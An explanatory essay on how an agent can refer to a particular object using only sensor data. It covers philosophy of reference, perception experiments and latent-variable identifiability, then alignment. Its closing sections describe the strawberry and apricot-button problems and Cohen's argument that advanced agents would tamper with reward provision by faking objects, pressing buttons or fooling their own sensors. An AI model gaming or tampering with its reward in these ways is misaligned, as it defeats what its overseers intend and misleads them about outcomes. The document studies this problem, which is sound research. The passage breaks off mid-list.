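# How an agent can refer to a specific object using only sensory data

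## What does it mean to refer to an object that is only sensed?

Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. Philosophers have mostly studied how words refer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) also lists concepts, mental maps and pictures as things that can refer. A variable in a robot's software may also refer. Reference is hardest to explain when an agent, whether animal or machine, has contact with the world only through a stream of sensor readings, such as pixel values. These readings are the agent's sense data, and they don't include the objects themselves. Yet the agent may need to track, describe or act on one particular flower, which is then the referent of its representation.

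Suppose a robot watches a garden bed through a camera. On Monday its owner outlines one red flower in the image and asks the robot to keep track of it. Other flowers of the same variety grow beside it. By Friday the flower has opened and leaned to the left, a neighbour has grown into its old place, and someone has bumped the camera. The robot now has to work out which patch of red pixels shows the owner's flower.

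The case is a camera version of one that John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, described in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) using a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a garden. Farm robots face the same problem in practice. *Robust Flower Cluster Matching Using The Unscented Transform* (2025) deals with Stickbug, a six-armed pollinating robot that has to find the same flower clusters again after the plants have grown and robot arms have disturbed them. The orchard-mapping method in *How to rewrite the stars* (2026) could still match more than 70% of the fruits in footage from a later date, but matching got harder as the plants changed shape, and the map probably needs redoing after a few weeks.

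### Four tasks in one garden

The robot might be doing any of four things, and success at one of them does not guarantee success at the rest.

Referring to an object that is only sensed might mean recognising its kind, such as finding the red flowers in an image. A system can do this without tracking which flower is which, and may even do better that way. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta vision system that finds everything matching a short phrase such as "striped cat". The system is split into a detector, which has to ignore which cat is which, and a tracker, which mainly tells the cats apart through a video. The split avoids a conflict between the two tasks.

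The owner asked the robot to track an individual. The robot can do this without knowing what kind of thing it is following. Savvy, the system in *Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons* (2026), keeps track of which object is which throughout a video, and which pixels belong to each, without needing names for them. Knowing the kind is also not enough to locate an individual. MIT CSAIL's *Method teaches generative AI models to locate personalized objects* gives the example of Bowser, a French bulldog at a dog park. Models of GPT-5's generation were very good at recognising a dog but poor at locating Bowser. A year earlier, Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues (2024) had found the same weakness in GPT-4o and other models. In *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples*, they gave models an example picture of an object and asked them to locate that object in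 a new scene.

*Show me the cup* (2016), a study of reference in neural networks, distinguishes two parts of referring to an object: characterisation, which means recognising the right sort of thing, and individuation, which means checking that exactly one thing of that sort is present. If someone asks for "the pencil" and there are three pencils on the desk, characterisation succeeds but individuation fails. "The red flower" fails in the same way in the robot's garden.

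Referring to the flower also means representing the flower itself and not its image. Suppose someone tapes a sharp photograph of the flower in front of the robot's lens. A representation of the pixel pattern would still be accurate, but a representation of the flower could now be wrong, because the real flower could wilt behind the photograph. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 problem of showing an AI a strawberry through a webcam depends on this difference (Yudkowsky, in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*). The difference is easy to miss because perception feels direct. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) points out that when a person seems to observe a ball on the floor, they have visual and perhaps tactile data, which the brain has assembled into "this specific ball". The particular ball is therefore an inference, as is the general idea of a ball.

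Finally, the robot might want something about the flower, for instance that it gets enough water. This is separate from reference, which depends on recognising, tracking and representing the flower. A robot could track the flower perfectly and not care whether it died. The two are connected only in that a preference is about whatever its representation refers to. Wentworth and David Lorell's *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants their spouse to be happy, not merely to look happy to them. If the robot's "flower" representation refers to a pixel pattern, then its wish for a healthy flower is a wish for healthy-looking pixels.

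### The tools, with one coin

Most theories of how an agent gets from readings to things use the language of probability, and one coin is enough to introduce it.

A bag holds two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, keeps it out of sight, and flips it twice. The agent learns only the results.

A generative model is a probability model of how the observed data come about. Here it has two steps: drawing one of the two coins, each with probability 1/2, and flipping it twice, with that coin's probability of heads. The coin's identity is a latent variable, one that the agent does not observe but that helps explain what it does observe. In the garden, the pixels correspond to the flips, and the flower, its position and the light falling on it are latent variables.

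The model runs from causes to data. An agent needs to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does that:

P(coin | flips) = P(flips | coin) × P(coin) / P(flips)

The bar means "given". P(coin) is the prior, the probability before any data, which is 1/2 for each coin. Suppose the first flip is heads. The overall chance of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the probability of the heads-heavy coin rises to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. After a second head it is 0.81 × 0.5 / 0.41, or about 0.988, so the agent is nearly sure which coin it is without ever having seen it.

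Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is on average, in bits. If the variable's possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values. When two coins are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. After one flip, whichever way it lands, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The drop of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between coin and flip, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the coin reduces uncertainty about the flip by the same 0.53 bits.

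The two flips also share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. Before any flip, the chance of heads on the second is 0.5. Once the first has landed heads, it is 0.82. But if the agent learns that the coin is the heads-heavy one, the chance of heads on the second flip is 0.9, whatever the first flip was. This is called conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other.

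Two camera frames taken a minute apart resemble each other largely because the same flower stood in front of the lens both times. They also share the weather and the tilt of the camera, so a model would need latent variables for these as well as for the flower's state to make the frames independent once those variables are known. Searching for variables that make its readings independent in this way is therefore a roughly correct way for an agent to look for objects.

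A model can predict well without containing a coin. For example, another model of the same game assigns probability 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails, and 0.09 to each of the mixed orders. These probabilities match the two-coin model's exactly, but this model has no coin in it. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* makes the same point with a loaded die, which an agent could model through an unknown bias or simply as a long series of rolls with complicated correlations.

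An agent's model can also contain a latent variable that refers to nothing. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent whose model covers only Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but whose input comes from a photosensor in an office. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly but predicts badly, and nothing in the office corresponds to the moving patterns in its model.

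### What "only sensory data" can mean

Whether sensory data can single out an object depends on what else comes with the data, and people who disagree may simply be making different assumptions about what that includes.

On the strictest interpretation, "only sensory data" means that the agent makes no assumptions at all, not even that its data have causes. The agent in the coin game then cannot refer to the coin. It can count heads and tails, but it cannot infer a coin from the counts, because the table of four probabilities fits them just as well. It cannot even predict the next flip, since that requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. More data would not help with either problem.

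Most theories of learning allow more than that. They give the agent a prior, which is a generative model, or a large family of them, with probabilities assigned before the first reading. The agent can then infer hidden causes, as it did with the coin after two flips. Identifying an individual object is harder. If we add a third coin to the bag, an exact twin of the heads-heavy one, and give each coin a prior of 1/3, ten heads in a row will all but rule out the tails-heavy coin and leave each twin with a probability of almost exactly one half. More flips can't help the agent tell the twins apart, because both give every sequence of flips the same probability. The agent can therefore learn which kind of coin produced the flips, but not which twin.

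Flowers are easier to tell apart. No two are exactly alike, they stand in different places, and a prior that flowers move slowly lets the robot use a flower's position on Tuesday to find it on Wednesday. With enough frames, the robot could distinguish all the flowers in the bed, but it still could not work out from the images which of them its owner cares about.

To refer to one specific flower, the agent needs an act of pointing, such as Monday's outline. The philosophy of names has a close parallel. On descriptivist theories, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description that a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected that most people who use the name "Feynman" know only that he was a physicist, which is true of many people, yet they still refer to Feynman. On the rival causal theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a name begins with a dubbing,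 in which someone names a thing while perceiving it. Later uses of the name refer to that thing through a chain of links back to the dubbing. The outline is a kind of dubbing. It doesn't need a description that fits only one flower, but it doesn't provide the link that is still needed between Friday's pixels and Monday's flower.

The amount of information needed to pick out an object depends on the agent's prior. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible sets of pixels, so picking out one from scratch takes 10,000 bits. If the robot has already divided the scene into eight objects, picking one takes three bits. Children seem to start with something like the robot's division of the scene. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before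 they learn the word.

Even then, the gesture needs interpreting. If a user draws a box around one dog and gives it to Carion and colleagues' system as an example of a concept, the system marks every dog in the picture. In earlier versions, the box meant that one dog. The pixels and the box are the same in both cases, but the engineers chose a different convention for what the box means. A reader of *Pointing to a Flower* similarly asked how a program can determine that a person pointing means the whole flower, since a petal is also an object.

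Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up these questions because instructions concern things in the world, while training signals arrive through sensors. Yudkowsky observed that almost none of the goals a person would give an advanced agent can be achieved just by making it see certain pixels. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth wrote that the main conceptual barrier to alignment is the question of what a model's latent variables correspond to in the world. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) gives a plainer motive, using the example of a human and a robot looking at a tree. If they try to talk about it, will they be talking about the same thing?

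## Why can observations fail to settle which object is meant?

The coins in the bag were duplicates by stipulation. But in *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that any object might have a duplicate somewhere, and that no description, however long, rules this out.

### A garden with a duplicate

Suppose the robot's owner, instead of outlining the flower, describes it as red, with eleven petals and a tear in the third, growing 40 centimetres from a grey wall with a Y-shaped crack. Even if the description covered the whole town, it would fit two flowers if a distant town matched this one in every detail. The argument holds as long as such a town is possible. The owner would be thinking about this flower whether or not the duplicate existed, so something other than the description must connect the thought to the flower.

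The wording of some descriptions lets them fit one thing at most. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, discusses "the first dog born at sea". Strawson replied that people who used such a description with no link to their own surroundings would have no reason, beyond general probability, to think that it fitted anything. (A perfect duplicate also causes trouble here. If two dogs were born at the same moment in two matching oceans, neither was the first.)

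Strawson's solution begins with perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, a hearer can pick out a thing either by perceiving it now or by a description that must ultimately relate it to something the hearer perceives now. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on Strawson, gives the example of Mahler. "The Austrian composer who died in 1911" might also fit a second man in a duplicate region, but "the author of that music now playing" picks out only one man, even if a matching concert is under way elsewhere. Once speaker and hearer share a point of reference and some directions, they can locate everything else in space and time relative to these, even in a universe that repeats itself.

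The robot can do the same with "the flower just left of centre in front of this camera". The duplicate town contains a duplicate robot that receives the same pixels and runs the same program, but its representation refers to the flower in its own town. So the referent depends on the robot's location as well as on its data and program.

This deals with duplication while the flower is in view. Afterwards, the robot has to keep its frame of reference up to date by recognising some things it saw before. Bayne worries that this is circular, because recognising an object again depends on positions, positions depend on distances, and measuring a distance means carrying a rigid rod from place to place and assuming it is still the same rod. Strawson held that nobody can coherently doubt all such identifications while still thinking in terms of one continuing space. That seems right, but it shows only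 that a thinker must trust some of them. It doesn't settle whether the robot should trust the wall or the watering can after someone has bumped the camera.

The frame need not be literally spatial. Strawson imagined a creature that could only hear and asked whether it could think of sounds as existing independently of it. His best candidate to replace space was a continuous "master sound", which the creature could use to place other sounds much as people place objects in space.

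### "That one"

This reply depends on perceptual contact, so we need to know what that contact consists of. Kripke's account of naming doesn't explain it, because in the standard case whoever gives the name already perceives the object. Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that the thinker needs a continuing flow of information from the object, good enough to locate it.

Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, illustrates this with a tourist on the Oklahoma prairie. The guide says "That is a prairie dog" and, a moment later, "That is a prairie chicken". The rules for using "that" have not changed, but the referent has. Prairie chickens are hard to spot, and the tourist may be looking straight at one without telling it apart from the hummocks. The guide can add a description: three hummocks, a rock on the left, and ten feet in front of them something like a shadow. This helps only if it gets the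 tourist to see the bird. Clark concludes that the senses must have their own capacity to pick things out, which language then relies on.

John Campbell proposes that spatial attention provides this capacity. When a person attends to a place, the visual system binds together the colour, shape and motion there. Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, object that the conscious image Campbell starts from already involves concepts, so he has linked one representation to another rather than to the world. They also cite evidence that vision separates a scene into individual objects before it binds their features.

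Raftopoulos and Müller prefer to rely on object files, temporary records that the visual system opens for each thing it separates from the scene. *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) summarises the classic experiment, by Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs (1992). A letter appeared briefly in a box, which then moved. Seeing a letter normally affects how people respond to it shortly afterwards, and this effect moved with the box instead of staying where the letter had been. According to Raftopoulos and Müller, opening the file fixes the reference of "that". A person can take a thing for a bird, realise that it is a plane, and think of it all along as the same thing.

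Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that early vision has four or five pointers, or visual indexes, which attach to things without using any description of them. His main evidence came from a tracking task. A participant sees between eight and 24 identical shapes, a few of which flash. All of them then move unpredictably for around ten seconds, and the participant has to say which ones had flashed. People can follow up to five targets among ten shapes. Since the shapes look alike, only location distinguishes one from another at any moment, so Pylyshyn and Ron Storm simulated an observer who visits each target in turn and updates a list of stored locations. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (Ayare and Srivastava, 2024) reports that the simulated observer scored about 30%, compared with 87% for people.

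If the indexes attach to individuals, though, people should also know which target is which, and they often don't. In a 2004 experiment by Pylyshyn, each target had a label at the start. After ten seconds of tracking, participants picked out the targets with 70% accuracy but gave them the right labels only 30% of the time. Other researchers found that people can follow eight objects with 94% accuracy if the objects move slowly enough, which doesn't fit a fixed limit of four or five indexes. In Ayare and Srivastava's own experiments, participants were as accurate at labelling targets as at picking them out for up to three objects, but the two accuracies differed for more than three.

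Their alternative needs no indexes. The model has one map of where objects are and another of where attention is. When an attended spot no longer contains an object, attention shifts to a nearby one. This reproduces the gap between tracking the targets and telling them apart. The model also suggests that the 1988 simulation did badly because it assumed attention had to sweep across the space between objects. Later evidence indicates that attention jumps instead.

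Perception can pick out one of two identical-looking objects in view. But tracking that object over time may rely only on a rule of thumb that whatever is nearest to its last position is the same object. When objects are crowded together, this rule fails without the person noticing.

Perceptual contact also doesn't settle what sort of thing the person has picked out. Tyler Burge and Susan Carey hold that object files track three-dimensional, cohesive, bounded bodies. E. J. Green argued in a talk, summarised in the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Objects, Object Files, and Object Principles* (2016), that they follow the much looser rules by which vision groups elements into a figure. In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green find evidence against the views that all, none or a special few of the properties that perception assigns to a thing help determine which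 thing it is about. They conclude that the set of properties is flexible. In an everyday example from the Mahler handout, someone points at a badly garbled performance of the Sixth Symphony and says "that music". It is unclear whether they mean the symphony or the noise in the room.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine illustrated this problem in *Word and Object* (1960) with a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and anyone who points to the rabbit also points to these.

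The linguist might try to settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" by pointing at the ears, then at the tail, and asking whether this is the same gavagai. That requires knowing which local expression means "is the same as". If the linguist translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker's "yes" is also consistent with "undetached rabbit part". Quine claimed that adjusting the translation of words for sameness, number and plural in this way can always make a translation like "undetached rabbit part" fit what the speaker says.

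Much of the answer is what the speaker and the linguist already share when they meet. Pylyshyn's tracking experiments show that people can follow simple figures but not every cluster of features, even when the cluster is plainly visible and well defined. If both people's visual systems track rabbits as single units, the linguist's guess is sensible. Wentworth and Lorell add that separately trained neural networks are often similar enough internally for engineers to graft part of one onto another. They respond to Quine with a mathematical condition on latent variables that guarantees translation between agents whose predictions agree.

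Shared machinery makes agreement likely, at least between similar agents, but it does not show that the odd translation is wrong. This is a smaller problem for the robot than it seems, because the flower, its undetached parts and its Friday stage are all in the same place, and none of them is the neighbouring flower. Quine's argument leaves open what sort of thing the owner means, but not which plant. That distinction starts to matter when the flower drops its petals, or when the owner takes a cutting and it roots.

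Quine is also associated with a more general problem, that two theories can make the same predictions while describing different worlds. The two-coin model and the bare table of four probabilities were one such pair. A more troubling pair concerns individual objects. A leaf blows across the lens and hides the flower for a second. On one theory, the same flower was there throughout, while on the other, it vanished behind the leaf and an exact replica took its place. As with the twin coins, more data cannot help the robot choose between them. If it gives the replacement odds of one to a million before the leaf passes, the odds will still be one to a million after a year of video.

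Human vision also relies on a prior, a built-in preference about what counts as one continuing object. Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn found that people keep tracking a shape that disappears gradually along an edge and comes back the same way, as it would if it passed behind something. They do much worse if the shape vanishes suddenly, or shrinks to a point and then grows back, even though it returns at the same time and place. This prior works well in a world that contains leaves and few replicas, but the observations in this case are not evidence for or against it.

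### Swapping every referent at once

Quine's alternatives overlap with the rabbit, but Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that alternatives need not be anywhere near the original object. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* gives the usual example, in which "cat" applies to cherries. The referents of all the words are changed together so that each sentence keeps its truth value.

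A hypothetical world contains only three things, in a row from left to right: a flower, a stone and a snail. Only the flower is red, and only the snail moves. If we shift every referent along by one place, the stone replaces the flower as a referent, the snail replaces the stone, and the flower replaces the snail.

| Expression | Ordinary referent | Shifted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Rosa" | the flower | the stone |
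| "Rocky" | the stone | the snail |
| "Sid" | the snail | the flower |
| "red" | the flower | the stone |
| "moves" | the snail | the flower |
| "is left of" | flower–stone, flower–snail, stone–snail | stone–snail, stone–flower, snail–flower |

"Rosa is red" is true on the ordinary interpretation because "Rosa" refers to the flower and "red" applies to it. It is also true on the shifted interpretation, where "Rosa" refers to the stone and "red" applies to the stone. "Rosa is left of Sid" is true on the shifted interpretation because the pair stone–flower is on the list for "left of". "Rocky moves" is false on both interpretations.

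The same goes for every sentence in this language. The shift pairs off the objects one to one, so an object belongs to a class exactly when its stand-in belongs to the shifted class, and adding "not", "and", "every" or "some" doesn't change this. Three objects allow six interpretations, including the ordinary one, and ten objects allow 3,628,800. Observation doesn't reduce the number, because the agent learns from it which whole sentences are true, and the same sentences are true under every interpretation. Lewis (1984) says in *Putnam's Paradox* that the mathematician Max Newman anticipated the argument in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell's theory of perception.

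One natural response is that "Rosa" refers to the flower because the flower causes the robot to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, because if the robot adds "Rosa refers to whatever causes its use" to its other beliefs, the words "refers" and "causes" can be reinterpreted along with the rest. David Lewis thought this reply misses the proposal, which requires the flower to be the actual cause, whatever the robot's sentence about causes may mean. For example, light travels from the flower to the camera whether or not the robot has a theory of light.

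Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep the debate going forever by asking how the words in each new answer got their reference. He thinks this is only a fact about the rules of debate, since a person might lose every round and still have correctly described what makes their words refer. Lewis seems right about this, and he draws the useful lesson that what people say and think does not determine what they refer to, or even how their reference is determined.

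Lewis himself preferred a constraint that was not causal: some things and classes are better suited to be referents than others because they follow real similarities and differences in nature. Philosophers usually call these things and classes natural, and Lewis thought naturalness came in degrees. He ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things, an invented class that covers, roughly, things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. A single object made up of his coffee, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe ranks very low, though he could still refer to it. On his view, the right interpretation makes most of people's beliefs true and gives their words natural referents, as far as it can do both.

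In the real world, preferring natural interpretations rules out most permutations. If the referents of a full vocabulary are shifted at random, "red" will apply to a jumble of snails, bricks and teaspoons. This preference helps less with individuals than with kinds, because the stone is as natural an object as the flower. A shifted interpretation can be recognised by the unnatural mix of things its general words apply to, and a world of three things has little room for such a mix. If the permutation swaps two perfect duplicates, every general word keeps the same referents, so naturalness cannot favour either twin. The only remedy left is Strawson's, which is to link one of them to the agent's own position.

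Critics also ask what naturalness is. If a natural class is one with a short description, then which classes are natural depends on the language. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" needs the long definition. If naturalness doesn't depend on language, someone still has to explain why a brain or a program would end up using the natural classes. Lewis's constraint doesn't explain this, because it concerns only the referents and not how anyone is connected to them. Theories of learning might, by showing that natural classes are the ones that make prediction easy. Without some such explanation, appealing to naturalness leaves the problem largely unsolved.

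### What the representation is for

Suppose the constraint on reference is causal. The flower reflects light, the light forms an image on the sensor, the sensor produces pixel values, and the pixel values change a variable in the robot's memory. The flower, the light, the image and the pixel values are all causes of that change, so causation alone does not determine which one the variable refers to.

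A causal link alone also cannot account for error. Pylyshyn (2009) describes the relation between an index and its object as purely causal, and he had earlier accepted that such a relation leaves no room for misperception. But when a participant's attention slips from one moving shape to an identical one, the participant has made a mistake, which the theory cannot count as one if the index simply refers to whatever is now driving it.

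Functional theories of reference supply the missing standard. The best known, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, starts from what a representation is for, in the sense that a heart is for pumping blood. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, including a pellet that someone flicks past it. Its ancestors survived because snapping got them food, so on Millikan's account the signal in the frog's brain is about food, and it is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. Evolution provides the purpose in this case, but learning can also provide one.

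The frog's evolutionary history does not fully settle what its signal is about. Whenever the frog's ancestors caught a fly, there was also a small dark shape on the retina, so the signal could also be about the shape, in which case the frog was right about the pellet. Millikan's answer is to look at the parts of the animal that use the signal. The tongue and the stomach did their job only when there was a fly, because a dark shape alone provides no food. This gives a principled reason to prefer the distant cause, the fly, over the shape on the retina. It does not fully determine whether the signal means "fly", "insect" or "food", because all three were present on the same occasions.

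Researchers have tried to settle such a question experimentally in bats. Clark describes how James Simmons played bats artificial echoes that made them react as though an insect were in front of them. The bats could distinguish a steady echo from one whose delay jittered by only 10 to 15 nanoseconds. A real insect returns several overlapping echoes from different parts of its body. The bat might hear these as a peculiar tone, which is a feature of the sound, or as two points at different distances, which is a feature of the insect. One group concluded in 1989 that bats treat the difference as a quality independent of range, but Simmons's experiments suggested that they hear points in space. If Simmons is right, the bat's hearing is organised around the distant object, and a bat that strikes at an artificial echo has made a mistake about an insect.

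To explain reference to one particular object, the theory needs a more specific history. Any fly will do for a frog, but a seal has to find its own pup in a crowded colony. A mechanism with that history makes a mistake if it settles on the wrong pup, however similar the two are. The garden robot is in a worse position. Suppose its engineers trained it by comparing its outlines with ones that people had drawn on video frames. A program that follows flowers and a program that follows whatever people would outline would have earned the same score on every frame, and the robot's history contains no equivalent of the frog's stomach to distinguish between them.

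### Rotating the latent variables

Statisticians met the same difficulty independently, and in their version a few lines of algebra prove it. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent latent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In the garden, z₁ might be how far the flower has swayed to one side and z₂ how bright the light is. Their joint probability density is

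p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a plot of it looks the same from every direction. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

When we square w₁ and w₂ and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂². A rotation also preserves area, so w₁ and w₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂. They are therefore also independent standard Gaussians.

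Suppose the camera delivers two readings, x₁ = 2z₁, which tracks the sway, and x₂ = z₂, which tracks the light. In terms of the new variables, x₁ = √2(w₁ + w₂) and x₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2. If the sway and the light are both at 1, the readings are 2 and 1. In the rival model, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = √2, which give the same readings. The two models produce the same readings with the same frequencies, but the latent variables in the first are the sway and the light, while each latent variable in the rival is an equal mix of the two. The same holds for any rotation angle and any function that turns latent variables into pixels, including a deep neural network, because the rival model can undo the rotation before applying that function.

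Gaussian variables are unusually bad in this respect. If z₁ and z₂ are instead fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, then after the same rotation w₁ is zero exactly when w₂ is not. The two are no longer independent, so an agent that requires independence can reject them. This is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent sources from mixed signals. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) recounts that assuming non-Gaussian latent variables is enough when the readings are weighted sums of them, but that the problem becomes ill-posed again once the mixing can be nonlinear.

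Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone cannot reveal the real sources of data when those sources may have been mixed nonlinearly. Any two continuous readings can be turned into an independent pair by replacing the first with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among cases that share the same first reading. Starting with the second reading instead generally gives a different independent pair. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar impossibility for neural networks trained to separate the factors behind images without labels. They also trained more than 12,000 such models and found that the random starting point and the settings could matter more than the choice of method.

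Researchers instead want identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the latent variables up to harmless relabelling. *TRACE* (2026) defines relabelling as harmless if each learned variable is a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function of one true variable, though the order of the variables may differ. For example, a model may measure the sway in inches and list it second, but no learned variable may combine the sway with the light.

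The usual way to rule out such rotations is to find something that affects the latent variables differently. In the garden, let the variance of the light be 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while the sway keeps a variance of 1 all day. The covariance of the rotated variables w₁ and w₂, a measure of how they vary together, is half the difference between the two variances. It is zero in the morning but (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the afternoon, so w₁ and w₂ are not independent, and the agent can reject that rotation. For a rotation by an angle θ, the covariance is sin θ cos θ times the difference. In the afternoon this is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those rotations only swap the variables or flip their signs. The time of day is an auxiliary variable, an extra observation that changes how the latent variables are distributed.

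Changes over time can resolve the ambiguity without a label. If the sway has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and the brightness only 0.1, then w₁ in one frame and w₂ in the next have a covariance of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, which again reveals the rotation. If both change at the same rate, the ambiguity returns. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists other approaches from recent work, including interventions on the system, several views of the same scene, and restrictions on which latent variables can affect which.

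Such results are progress, but they have limits. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the main theorems about auxiliary variables apply as the amount of data grows to infinity, so they don't establish how much data is enough. Knowing the right model also doesn't reveal a latent variable's value on a given occasion. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this concern to Edwin Wilson's review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence. Wilson noticed that many different constructed variables could serve as Spearman's single factor.

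Suppose one latent variable with variance 1 drives four readings, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. The best estimate from the four readings captures 0.8 of the latent variable's variance and leaves 0.2 undetermined. Adding any Gaussian noise that has variance 0.2 and is independent of the readings to that estimate gives a variable that fits the model exactly as well as the true one. Subtracting the same noise gives another that fits equally well, but the correlation between the two is only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With 99 readings, the correlation rises to 0.98. Recording the same four readings more often does not raise it. Some statisticians regard this indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, while Peeters argues that calling it uncertainty doesn't remove it, and that the remedy is more readings of different kinds. A camera with a million pixels can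 leave little undetermined about a flower, provided that the pixels carry separate information about it and don't all repeat the same glare.

None of this replaces the owner's outline for an agent that wants one particular object, because the order of the latent variables is never determined and nothing in the model marks one flower as the owner's. The auxiliary information also sometimes presupposes the answer. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) recovers the hidden properties of physical systems from many recordings, and it breaks the rotational symmetry by using knowledge of which recordings come from the same system. In the garden, the robot would need to know which frames show the same flower, which is what the owner asked it to work out.

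## How can an agent mean the cause of its sensor readings and not the readings?

Even a robot with separate latent variables for the flower, the light and the camera might have a goal that concerns only its pixels. Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem illustrates this possibility. A teacher holds objects in front of a webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The teacher is labeling the object that causes the pixels, but the learner may take the label to describe a class of pixel patterns. A machine with that concept could then achieve a goal about strawberries by putting a picture of one in front of its own webcam.

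In 2016 Yudkowsky suggested a toy version of the problem, which he still expected to be hard. Researchers would have to build a program that (a) has a causal model of its environment, (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data, (c) can learn a goal and pursue it, and (d) could fool its own sensors or make fake objects. They would then have to show that (e) it pursues the real thing even when it could fool itself. The test depends on (d), because a program that can't fool its sensors or make fakes behaves the same way whether it has learned to pursue the object or the sensor readings.

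### Why the training data cannot choose

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on a website about AI alignment, describes the same problem for an agent that learns from rewards. Suppose people want an apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a reward button when they see one there. This works as long as button presses coincide with apricots on the plate. It may stop working once the agent can easily make fake apricots, press the button itself, or change the signal the button sends.

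The page formalizes this problem with many environmental variables, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Let E₁ be 1 when a real apricot is on the plate and E₂ be 1 when a convincing fake is there. The observer presses the button in either case. During training, the engineers restrict the agent's actions so that it cannot make fakes, and E₂ is always 0. "The goal is an apricot" and "the goal is a button press" then make the same predictions for every training example. As with the twin coins, more data of the same kind does not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

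An example with a fake apricot would separate these hypotheses, whereas nothing could separate the coins. But the engineers need someone to label the example correctly, and the most important fakes to label are those that fool the observer.

Arbital discusses two approaches. One is to identify E₁ as a latent variable while the agent is still passive, and then build an agent that keeps pursuing E₁ as its abilities grow. The other is to train the agent not to tamper. Engineers would repeatedly give it new ways to get rewards without apricots, and an extra signal marking those rewards as fake. Later they would switch the signal off and hope the agent had learned not to tamper in general. Yudkowsky thought the second approach was easier to try but less likely to solve the underlying problem. If a stranger started interfering with the button, an agent that had only learned not to tamper itself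 might have no reason to keep working on apricots.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. Whatever people reward the agent for, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

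Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns how its actions affect future rewards and picks actions to increase them. Two models fit everything it has seen. On the box model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the camera model, it equals the number that the camera sees. (Cohen calls them the distal and proximal models.)

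His argument then needs several assumptions about an advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for information when the information is worth the price.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.

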